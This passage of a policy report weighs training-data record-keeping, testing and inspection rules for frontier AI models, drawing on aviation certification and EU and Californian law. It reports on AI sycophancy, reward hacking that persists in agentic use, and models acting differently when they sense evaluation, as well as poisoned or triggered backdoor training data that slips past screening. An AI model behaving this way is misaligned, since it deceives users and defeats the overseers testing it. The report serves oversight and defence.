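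Random sampling is even less likely to turn up one of a few hundred poisoned documents than to turn up hazardous text. If 300 of 15 billion documents were poisoned, an inspector would have to read about 150 million to be likely to see one, and would then have to recognise it.

Screening every document by software avoids the sampling problem, but the software can still fail to recognise harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of a poisoned set. Capping the share of suspect data that a developer may use would therefore offer little reassurance.

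### Are data rules futile for these risks?

One could read this evidence as a reason for regulators to stop asking about training data when they are concerned about unexpected behaviour. An inspector could have read every number in the owl experiment without finding anything about owls. Inspecting data takes effort, and a clean report might make people overconfident. If the danger shows only in the finished model, that effort would be better spent on testing the model.

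This is a persuasive argument against approving a model because its data look harmless, but a much weaker one against keeping records. Betley and colleagues could tell that deception mattered because they knew exactly how their data sets differed. In the subliminal experiments, inspecting the text revealed nothing, but a record of which model wrote it, and of the weights that model started from, would have revealed the risk before training began. If a developer discovers that one of its models is misaligned, it can use such a record to find every later model trained on that model's output, even without knowing how the trait is passed on.

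Records also help developers find the cause after something has gone wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. OpenAI could diagnose this because it knew what it had changed. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to a fictional company from published experiments on deceptive AI, and Anthropic attributed this to transcripts of those experiments in the training data.

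Aviation combines records from development with records from operation. EASA distinguishes three uses for operational records. An airline monitors whether it is using the system safely, the manufacturer looks for deviations from the behaviour it expected, and accident investigators reconstruct the sequence of events. Official investigators do this to prevent further accidents and leave others to assign responsibility. The investigator of an incident with a frontier model would likewise need logs of what the model did, as well as records of its training. Without the logs, the investigator would not know exactly which behaviour to explain. To confirm a suspected cause in the data, the investigator would probably have to train a smaller model on an altered data set.

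A developer could keep perfect data records and still release a model with a dangerous ability or a hidden trait, so the case for keeping such records does not depend on their predicting what a model will do.

### What has to rest on testing

Claims about what a model can do must be based on tests of that model. Data from smaller models help a developer decide what to test and when to expect a change, but a forecast that works for 39% of tasks cannot replace those tests. The developer should test the model at intervals during training and again at the end. The developer should also give the model the tools and instructions that a skilled user would. Without these, the tests show only what the model does with little help.

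Claims about how a model behaves should be tested outside the subject of its latest training. A company that fine-tunes a model on programming data will naturally test its programming, but that test would have missed most of the misalignment that Betley and colleagues found. When a fault is common, the range of questions matters more than the number. If a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of some type of question, 14 independent answers will very probably include at least one. Testing a model in conversation is also a poor substitute for testing it with tools. After ordinary safety training, the model that had learned to cheat in Anthropic's experiment behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

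Testing can also miss problems. Betley and colleagues trained one version of their model to be misaligned only when a particular trigger was present. Without the trigger, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, so a tester who did not know the trigger could ask many questions without finding the problem. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and if it then behaves better, the results will be too favourable. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human participants.

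Developers can reduce these problems by examining the model's internal activity, building tests from real tasks, and observing the model in use. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 allows for "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before anyone relies on it. A company could similarly run a new coding agent alongside its current one for a month and compare their work, while letting only the current one make changes.

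EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask how an applicant will detect and manage unexpected behaviour after deployment. A frontier developer should also be able to explain how it will do this before deployment. Anyone who notices an unexpected ability or behaviour would report it to the model's safety assessors, as aviation engineers do with a derived requirement. The assessors would record whether it changes their assessment, add a test for it, and run that test on every later version.

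## What existing rules already require of frontier training data

Frontier developers already have some legal duties concerning their training data, mostly under the EU AI Act of 2024. The Act has two sets of data rules. The first sets standards for the data used in AI systems with a sensitive purpose, such as sorting job applications. The second covers general-purpose models, including frontier models, and requires developers to describe their data but doesn't set standards for it. Of the two, aviation law draws only on the first.

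### Article 10 and its route into aviation

The Act calls systems with a sensitive purpose "high-risk". The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating borrowers. Under the amended text on the Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". The company must also consider where the data came from, how it prepared them, and which gaps would prevent it from complying.

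The intended purpose plays much the same role in Article 10 as the operational design domain does in aviation. If a company sells CV-sorting software to Portuguese hospitals, an inspector can check whether its data include nurses who trained in Brazil. But the company can state a purpose in one sentence, without the ranges and dependencies of an operational design domain, so experts may still disagree about whether the data are complete. European standards bodies are meant to supply more detail. A working group of their joint AI committee has taken up the subject, as its convenor explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025).

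Article 10 applies to aircraft only indirectly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* page, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. This duty falls on the Commission, not on manufacturers, and aviation authorities keep their own approval procedures. The duty originally covered rules made under six articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation. A 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, extended it to seven more, a change that *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes as a technical correction. EASA wrote its formal proposal for the fields of aviation that Article 108 originally named, but designed it so that other fields could adopt it later.

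The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a system now serves a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A system used solely to assist users or improve efficiency, without a safety role, no longer counts. A runway detector that helps pilots land safely would probably still qualify. The neural network that Collins Aerospace built to recommend cruise altitudes might not, if its only purpose is efficiency. EASA could still regulate both under ordinary aviation law.

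### Documentation for general-purpose models

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains that the European Commission's guidelines use a threshold of 10^23 arithmetic operations in training to help decide which models are general-purpose. Frontier models far exceed this threshold. According to the Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against attackers and report serious incidents.

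Annex XI of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, requires developers to describe their data in the technical documentation. They must give the data's type and origin, the number of data points and their main characteristics, and explain how they obtained, selected and filtered the data. They must also describe any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias. A developer could report that its data contain almost no Yoruba and still meet these requirements.

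Developers of most open models are exempt from preparing this documentation. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, but does not have to publish its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of an open frontier model must document its training data like any other frontier developer.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form for the technical documentation. The developer ticks boxes for the origins of its data, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data, and gives the number of data points to at least two significant figures. It then describes how it selected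 the data, what they cover, how it processed them, and what it did about unsuitable sources and bias. The recommended lengths of these five descriptions add up to 1,400 words, for a training set that in the form's own example contains 15 trillion tokens.

The developer keeps each version of the form for ten years after the model's release. Regulators see it only if they ask, and they must state a legal basis and a purpose and request only the items they strictly need. The chapter also commits developers to check the quality and integrity of the information they document, but this commitment doesn't extend to the training data itself.

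### Products that fall under both sets of rules

A company that builds a high-risk product on a frontier model has to deal with both sets of rules. Suppose the CV-sorting company uses a frontier model it did not train. Read literally, Article 10 requires the training data behind its product to be representative of job applicants, but the company has never seen most of that data. In such cases, EASA applies its data quality requirements only to the test data. Article 10 makes the same exception only for systems that involve no model training.

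The CV-sorting company can combine several data sets to meet the standard, so it could try to fill gaps with its own fine-tuning data. But it would need to know what the frontier model's data lacked. According to the European Commission's *Annex 12* page, the model's developer must tell such companies the type and origin of its data and how it curated them. Under the Code's form, the company would likewise receive the description of how the developer processed the data, but only regulators would receive the descriptions of what the data cover and what the developer did about bias.

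Under the Code, if the company asks for further information that it needs to understand the model and comply with the Act, the developer must normally supply it within 14 days, subject to trade secrecy. Since 31 July 2026, a company that believes the developer has broken the rules has also been able to complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Moving the form's description of the scope of the data into the column for such companies would solve much of the problem.

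### The public summary

Everyone else has to rely on the public summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and applies to open models too. The amount of detail depends on the source:

| Source of data | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Public data sets | The name of any that exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest |
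| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and the type, such as text or video |
| Other private data sets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Its own web crawling | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Which of its products supplied them |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that wrote them, if available on the market, and information about any others |

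The template is much less informative about quantities. The developer reports the amount of text as less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, and Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, would be in the same band as a model trained on ten times as much. The developer does not have to publish its data mixture. It describes the languages in the data, with particular attention to the EU's official ones, but need not give their shares. A reader therefore cannot use the summary to judge coverage as well as a frontier developer's own staff can with access to the data.

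The Commission designed the template largely for people with legal rights in the data. Its notice covers copyright and privacy first, then discrimination, research and competition. Safety comes up mainly in a remark that researchers could study the risks associated with the data. This helps explain why the template requires thousands of domain names but not the proportion of biology or computer code in the data.

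The template's section on synthetic data is nevertheless useful for safety, because it names some of the models that could have passed on hidden traits, such as the love of owls in the earlier experiment. It would be more useful if developers also had to state which original weights each of those models started from.

Reinforcement learning fits the template less well. The section on synthetic data concerns training on the outputs of "another AI model", and it is unclear whether this includes a model's own attempts at a task. A final section for all other sources should cover them, but it requires only a narrative description. Web pages that a model reads in operation do not count as training data unless the model learns from them, which suggests that pages read during reinforcement learning should count.

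### The Code's copyright and safety chapters

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers following the Code's copyright chapter crawl only pages they can lawfully access, obey machine-readable instructions such as robots.txt, avoid sites flagged for copyright infringement, and name a contact for rights holders' complaints. The chapter governs which data developers collect, but they can follow it without being able to trace a given page through later copying and filtering. The summary's template only recommends that developers tell a website's owner, on request, whether they used the site.

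*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and mentions training data in three of its main commitments. When a developer gathers background information on a risk, one method it may choose is to review the training data for signs of poisoning or tampering. Filtering the data is one of eight examples of how it might reduce a risk. When the developer reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, it includes a high-level description of the data and how they differ from those of its earlier models.

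Only the last of these is a firm duty. A developer could sign the Code, decide that other methods suit its model better, and neither filter hazardous text nor publish a reason. It would still have to convince the AI Office that the remaining risk was acceptable. The chapter therefore lets the developer choose its safeguards. Aviation rules likewise let the developer choose its means of compliance, but they also list data properties that it must address in every case, and the chapter has no such list.

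Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, and developers that refuse to sign it are still bound by the Act's duties. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Article 53, a developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

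### Which duties apply now

The AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The table combines the Commission's notice with the dates in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
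| Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Article 10, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Only the weaker of the two sets of data rules is in force for now. The AI Office can order a developer to correct a deficient summary and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will check whether a developer has completed the summary properly, but it will not look for particular works in the training data.

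The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model when companies in the same group develop both the model and the system. One authority can then examine a frontier developer's chatbot together with the model behind it, which should make it easier to compare the developer's data documentation with how people use the chatbot.

### American state laws and federal access

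California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024, is the American law closest to the EU's public summary requirement. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish documentation about their training data. The documentation must name the sources or owners of the data sets, explain how the data serve the system's intended purpose, and give the dates of collection and the number of data points, which may be a general range. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or purchased data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI has challenged it in court. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace, so it leaves out aviation, the one field with a detailed set of draft data requirements.

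California's SB 53, in force since the same date, targets catastrophic risks. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments in a report when they release a model. The report also lists the languages the model supports. Developers do not have to show that their training data in those languages are adequate, but the listing requirement could naturally be extended to include this.

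New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow SB 53 closely, but gave developers less time, 72 hours, to report safety incidents. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but sets no standard for training data.

The federal government focuses on the finished model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July. In November, The Information reported that the administration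 was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials also ask about training data.

### The aviation list beside existing law

The next table compares six of aviation's data requirements with these laws. The column for high-risk systems includes Article 10 and other articles from the same part of the Act.

| Aviation requirement | EU rules for high-risk systems | EU rules and Code for general-purpose models | State laws |
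|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | As complete as possible for the purpose; identify gaps | Describe what the data cover | AB 2013: number and types of data points |
| Representativeness | Sufficient for the purpose and setting | Describe languages, regions and any steps against bias | None |
| Traceability | Address the data's origin and preparation | Describe origin and processing; publish main sources | AB 2013: publish sources or owners |
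| Independence | Test data must allow an independent evaluation | Do not train on certain outside tests without permission | None |
| Integrity | Guard against data poisoning where appropriate | Checking for tampering is one suggested method | SB 53: protect unreleased weights, not data |
| Relevance | Relevant to the purpose | Describe any checks for unsuitable sources | AB 2013: explain how data serve the purpose |

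The entries for completeness and representativeness differ mainly because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to judge its data against. EU lawmakers avoided this difficulty by requiring a description of the data. The form also includes an answer of about 200 words on the uses the developer intends or prohibits. A regulator could compare that answer with the data description, but the form doesn't require the developer to do so.

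Existing law comes closest to aviation on traceability, but EASA expects a much more detailed trail. A frontier developer can complete the EU form with a general knowledge of its pipeline. It could name "web crawling" as the origin of a trillion tokens and describe its filters accurately without being able to say where any one document came from. General knowledge is also enough for AB 2013, because that law concerns data sets rather than the items in them.

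Article 10 mentions training, validation and testing data but does not explicitly forbid overlap between them. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation, which implies some separation but doesn't specify how much. Under the Code, developers give outside evaluators access to their released models and agree not to train on the inputs or outputs of the tests without the evaluators' express permission. This would stop a company from collecting private test questions through its own servers and using them in its next model, but not from picking up copies of public benchmarks in a web crawl, which is the more common problem. The chapter leaves detailed standards for evaluations to an appendix.

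To protect data integrity, Article 15 of the Act requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate the training data of high-risk systems. The Commission must take this requirement into account for aviation, and it resembles EASA's treatment of poisoning as a security problem. For general-purpose models, the Code's main security commitment deals mostly with theft of the model and unauthorised access to it. Stealing weights and altering training data exploit different weaknesses, so good protection against one may do little against the other.

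The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, makes a related criticism in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*. It argues that transparency rules should cover the aspects of development that matter most in the real world, and that many of these concern how developers handle data.

### Why developers use capability thresholds

The frontier safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all define their main thresholds by what a model could do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta considers whether a model would uniquely enable someone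 to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios.

None of these frameworks sets requirements for the completeness, representativeness or traceability of training data. Anthropic has come closest to committing to keep records. When it introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, its goals included keeping comprehensive central records of its critical development activities and using AI to search them for security threats and misconduct by insiders. The goal concerns security, but such records could also show who changed a data set and when.

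EU and Californian rules now reinforce the use of capability thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under the EU Code, developers divide each risk into measurable tiers defined by the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They also leave a safety margin, partly because tests may miss some of what a model can do.

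There are good reasons to base a threshold on capability. A threshold based on training data could not distinguish the largest Pythia model from the smallest, because both trained on the same text. A computation threshold could, but the same amount of computation produces a more capable model as training methods improve. If developers could reach a given ability with a third of the computation each year, a model that once took 10^25 operations would take about 10^24 after two years and fall below the old threshold. A capability threshold would still apply to it. A capability threshold also lets companies with very different methods follow the same rule, and lets an outsider check the result without seeing confidential data.

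The main weakness is that a developer discovers its model has crossed a capability threshold only after much of the training is done. That is early enough to restrict access to the model or strengthen its security, but too late to start keeping records of the training data. If a test shows unexpected skill in virology, the developer may want to know which sources contributed, but any web pages and reinforcement learning attempts it did not save may be gone.

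Samwald and colleagues make the same argument about incidents. They require developers to set up record-keeping in advance because incident information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before anyone notices a problem. Duties to keep training records should therefore depend on something the developer knows before training, such as how much computation it plans to use. Capability thresholds are better for deciding which safeguards the finished model needs.

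### Ways to add new data duties

Revising the Code would probably be the fastest way to add duties in the EU. The Commission could work with developers to add questions to the documentation form, such as what share of training tokens has a source the developer can identify. Developers could also agree, under the safety chapter, to search their training data for the test items in any evaluation they rely on. Both changes would fit the Code's purpose of helping developers comply with Articles 53 and 55. The new text would not bind companies that have not signed the Code, but the Commission could use it as a reference when judging whether their own methods are adequate.

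The Commission could also clarify the existing Code without revising it. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the Code's commitment on responsibility for risk within companies. The study turns good practice from other safety-critical industries into a checklist. A similar study could use aviation's experience to explain what an adequate review of training data involves. It would not be binding, but it would make a superficial review harder to defend.

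Harmonised standards have more legal weight than the Code. European standards bodies write them, and a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Developers may rely on the Code only until such a standard exists for general-purpose models. A standard could define what counts as overlap between training and test data, or how to sample records for a traceability check. But standards are slow to write. Delays in those for high-risk systems were one reason for the Omnibus, and aviation's own standard for machine learning has been in development since 2019.

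The Commission can amend Annex XI by a delegated act, which would bind every developer that must draw up technical documentation, including those that reject the Code. The Commission adopts delegated acts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which can block them. Article 53 allows such amendments "in light of evolving technological developments", and the growth of synthetic data and reinforcement learning since 2024 could plausibly justify one. A new item could require developers to document the models that generated their synthetic data, the tasks and grading programs used in reinforcement learning, and the results of their searches for test items.

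Annex XI only determines what the documentation contains, so the Commission could use this power to make developers disclose a gap to regulators but not to make them fill it. Requiring developers to describe their tracing system would encourage them to build one, since few would want to report that they had none. The Commission would need a stronger legal basis to require that the data themselves meet a standard.

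Article 53 also lets the Commission prescribe methods of measurement so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The provision lists computation and energy use "in particular", which leaves some room for other figures in Annex XI, and the number of data points is a good candidate. Developers' totals are ambiguous because developers repeat and rewrite text. A common method would have them report original, repeated and synthetic tokens separately.

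A duty to meet a data standard, such as filtering hazardous biological text from the training data of open-weight models, would probably require an amendment to the Act. The Act can be amended quickly. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and it became law the following July, although its main effect was to give companies more time, which is easier to agree on than a new burden. The Omnibus also contains a possible model for adding a data duty. It has the Commission write the Act's high-risk requirements into the separate EU regulation on machinery, so that specialists in those products can adapt them.

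American states can act without waiting for the EU. California could amend AB 2013 to require separate figures for synthetic data, or amend SB 53 to make companies explain in their published frameworks how they keep training records and separate their test data. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so any promise about data in a framework would be enforceable. Developers train a model once for all their markets, so a record-keeping rule in one large state would in practice cover the model everywhere. The Trump administration opposes such state regulation and, in a December 2025 executive order, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

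## Who would inspect the data, and at what cost

Duties to keep records and test filters are effective only if someone outside the company can check what the developer reports, but developers treat most of their training data as confidential. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty and have long relied on evidence that the public never sees.

### How aviation handles confidential evidence

In Europe, a manufacturer that wants approval for a new design first proposes a certification programme, which lists the applicable requirements and how the company will show that it meets each one. The company keeps the evidence in its archives, where EASA can inspect it. EASA examines only some of the evidence, which it chooses by considering how likely the company is to make a mistake that nobody notices and how serious that mistake would be. It judges the likelihood from the novelty of the design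 and the company's past performance.

The company checks the rest, provided it holds a design organisation approval. To get one, it has to show EASA that it has competent staff, documented procedures and an internal check in which a second engineer verifies the first engineer's evidence. The company can then approve minor changes to its designs without asking EASA. EASA audits the company periodically and can restrict or withdraw the approval.

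US and European authorities commonly hold four reviews of airborne software. At the first, reviewers read the plans before much development has been done. Finding a flaw then saves the company from repeating years of work. At the second, they pick some requirements and trace them to the code. At the third, they review the tests. At the fourth, they confirm that the finished software matches its records and that the remaining problems have been dealt with.

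The assurance level determines how much there is to review. DO-178C has 71 objectives for software at level A and 26 at level D. At level A, someone other than the author must confirm that the software meets 30 of the objectives, compared with two at level D.

Outsiders see very little of what the regulator inspects. After the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service, the passenger group Flyers Rights asked for the documents behind the decision. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency could withhold them as Boeing's confidential commercial information. Passengers therefore depend on the regulator to examine the evidence thoroughly, which the FAA failed to do when it first approved the aircraft.

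### How delegated checking failed at Boeing

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a sensor gave false readings to a flight control function called MCAS, which then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

US law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. About 1,500 Boeing employees did such work across the company's aircraft, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

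An international panel of regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not know. A House committee's 2020 report described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure.

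An inspection of training data could fail in the same way. Developers adjust their data mixture during training, so a regulator's approval of the original plan would soon be out of date unless developers had to report the changes. The employees who check the data also need protection from colleagues who want to release the model on time. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work.

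Paperwork can also be missing where something went wrong. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel during a repair and refitted it without the bolts that secure it. Investigators found no record of the removal, although Boeing's procedures required one, and could not establish who had done the work. The FAA's administrator later told the Senate that the agency had relied too much on auditing paperwork and too little on direct inspection.

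The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already calls for some internal checking. The European Commission's study of responsibility for risk lists four roles that a developer must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. But the Code has no equivalent of the approval that EASA grants to design organisations and can withdraw.

### Why developers keep their data secret

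Developers keep their training data secret partly for commercial reasons. A developer may spend a great deal on experiments to find a good data mixture that a competitor could then copy for free. In its lawsuit against California, Elon Musk's company xAI called its data sets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

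Developers also have other reasons to keep their training data confidential. A contract with a publisher may forbid them to reveal its terms, and records of users' conversations contain personal information. A detailed list of the websites used for training would also help an attacker decide where to plant poisoned text.

Naming sources can also invite lawsuits. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books shows how much a record of how data was acquired can cost a developer. More recently, two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits alleging that the companies behind xAI's Grok model had used pirated books, as Law360 reported in *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

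A regulator can address most of these concerns by keeping what it sees confidential. Fear of copyright claims deserves less sympathy, since a company has no legitimate interest in hiding an infringement, but that fear does give developers a reason to keep poor records. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by barring a safety regulator from giving records to private litigants without a court order. Rights holders would then gain little from the inspections, but they could still seek the same records from the developer in court.

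The argument for publishing more is that confidential inspection leaves the public dependent on the company and the regulator. A lawyer quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that the companies building these systems should not decide what the public learns about them. Independent researchers may also notice problems that an inspector misses.

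CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by supporters of California's law, objects that xAI took personal data and copyrighted works from others and is now claiming them as its own secrets. This is a fair criticism of any claim to own the individual works. But US trade secret law can protect a compilation even when each item in it is public, so the choice and proportions of sources may still be protected.

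### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It is the main legal test of how much a government can make them disclose. xAI sued in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

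On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strictly than political speech. The law firm Jones Walker cautions in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that the ruling did not hold that the law is constitutional.

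xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California replied that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information would end. Popular AI reports that the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November. The district court has paused its own proceedings, and developers still have to comply.

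The summaries published so far weaken xAI's argument about trade secrets. OpenAI's summary divides its training data into broad groups such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A competitor could hardly copy the data mixture from that description, but an inspector could not check much with it either. A victory for California would therefore not by itself settle whether a state may demand the detail a safety audit needs.

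A duty to file information confidentially would avoid much of the dispute, because xAI's main objections concern publication. It would raise other legal questions, some of which the Supreme Court considered in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data. The court held that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed trade secrets after promising by law to keep them confidential, but not if the company had submitted them knowing that the agency might publish them. A law on training data should therefore state from the start which parts of a filing may become public.

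### Checking data without publishing them

**Confidential filing** is the simplest option. The developer sends the regulator its data mixture, a list of its sources and the results of its own checks. The regulator can compare developers and notice, for instance, that a company claims to support a language for which it has almost no text. But the filing doesn't prove that the developer's statements are true. It also creates a second copy of the information, which a thief could steal or a careless official could leak, so the regulator should not collect more than it can protect.

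**On-site inspection** avoids that second copy. Inspectors choose random entries from the training run's log, and the developer produces the documents and their histories on its own computers. The inspectors take away their findings but no data. A few hundred entries can support a conclusion about billions if the log is genuine, but if the developer has prepared a false log for the visit, the sample shows only what that log contains.

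**A cryptographic commitment** makes it much harder to prepare such a log afterwards. The developer computes a hash of every document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which takes 34 rounds for 15 billion documents. It gives this 32-byte hash to the regulator before training. When an inspector later asks about a document, the developer supplies it with 34 other hashes (about a kilobyte), and the inspector uses them to recompute the final hash. If the developer had changed, added or removed any document since the commitment, the final hash would no longer match the regulator's copy.

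The calculation proves that a document belonged to the committed set, but not that the developer trained the model on that set or used no other data. The developer would have to file a new hash periodically, perhaps daily, for data generated during reinforcement learning.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any protocol by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced particular model weights. The paper combines several checks to do this.

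One of them concerns the random seed, which is used to generate the model's starting weights. If developers could choose these weights freely, they could take a model already trained on undeclared data and present its weights as random. Committing to a seed beforehand prevents this, because the verifier can generate the starting weights from the seed and compare them with the developer's. The same seed can also determine the order of the data.

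Another check relies on temporary overfitting, in which a model predicts text better just after training on it than it otherwise would. The verifier takes a checkpoint and measures how well it predicts the documents that the log lists as the most recent training data. If it predicts them no better than similar documents it was not trained on, the developer probably did not use them at that point. This test can expose data that a developer falsely claims to have used. It is less useful for finding undeclared data, because the verifier needs a copy of the text.

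The verifier can look for undeclared data by rerunning parts of the training from saved checkpoints. Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the developer secretly added data in 100 of them. If the verifier reruns 30 stretches chosen at random, or 3% of the run, it has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100. If the developer added data in only ten stretches, the verifier would have to rerun about 260 for the same chance.

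Even then, the verifier might not notice the difference. Honest reruns can differ slightly, so the comparison has to allow some variation, and a few hundred poisoned documents might change the weights by less than that. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier research on proving that someone had carried out a training run. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the procedures would work against new attacks or on much larger models.

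Later research has tried to remove some of these weaknesses. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) controlled how different chips round numbers, and reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia processor. With exact reproduction, a verifier who reran part of the training would detect even a small undeclared addition in that part. Their largest model had 117 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

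Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built a zero-knowledge proof that lets a verifier confirm that training followed the rules without seeing the data or the weights. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of a network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a million steps would take more than 28 years.

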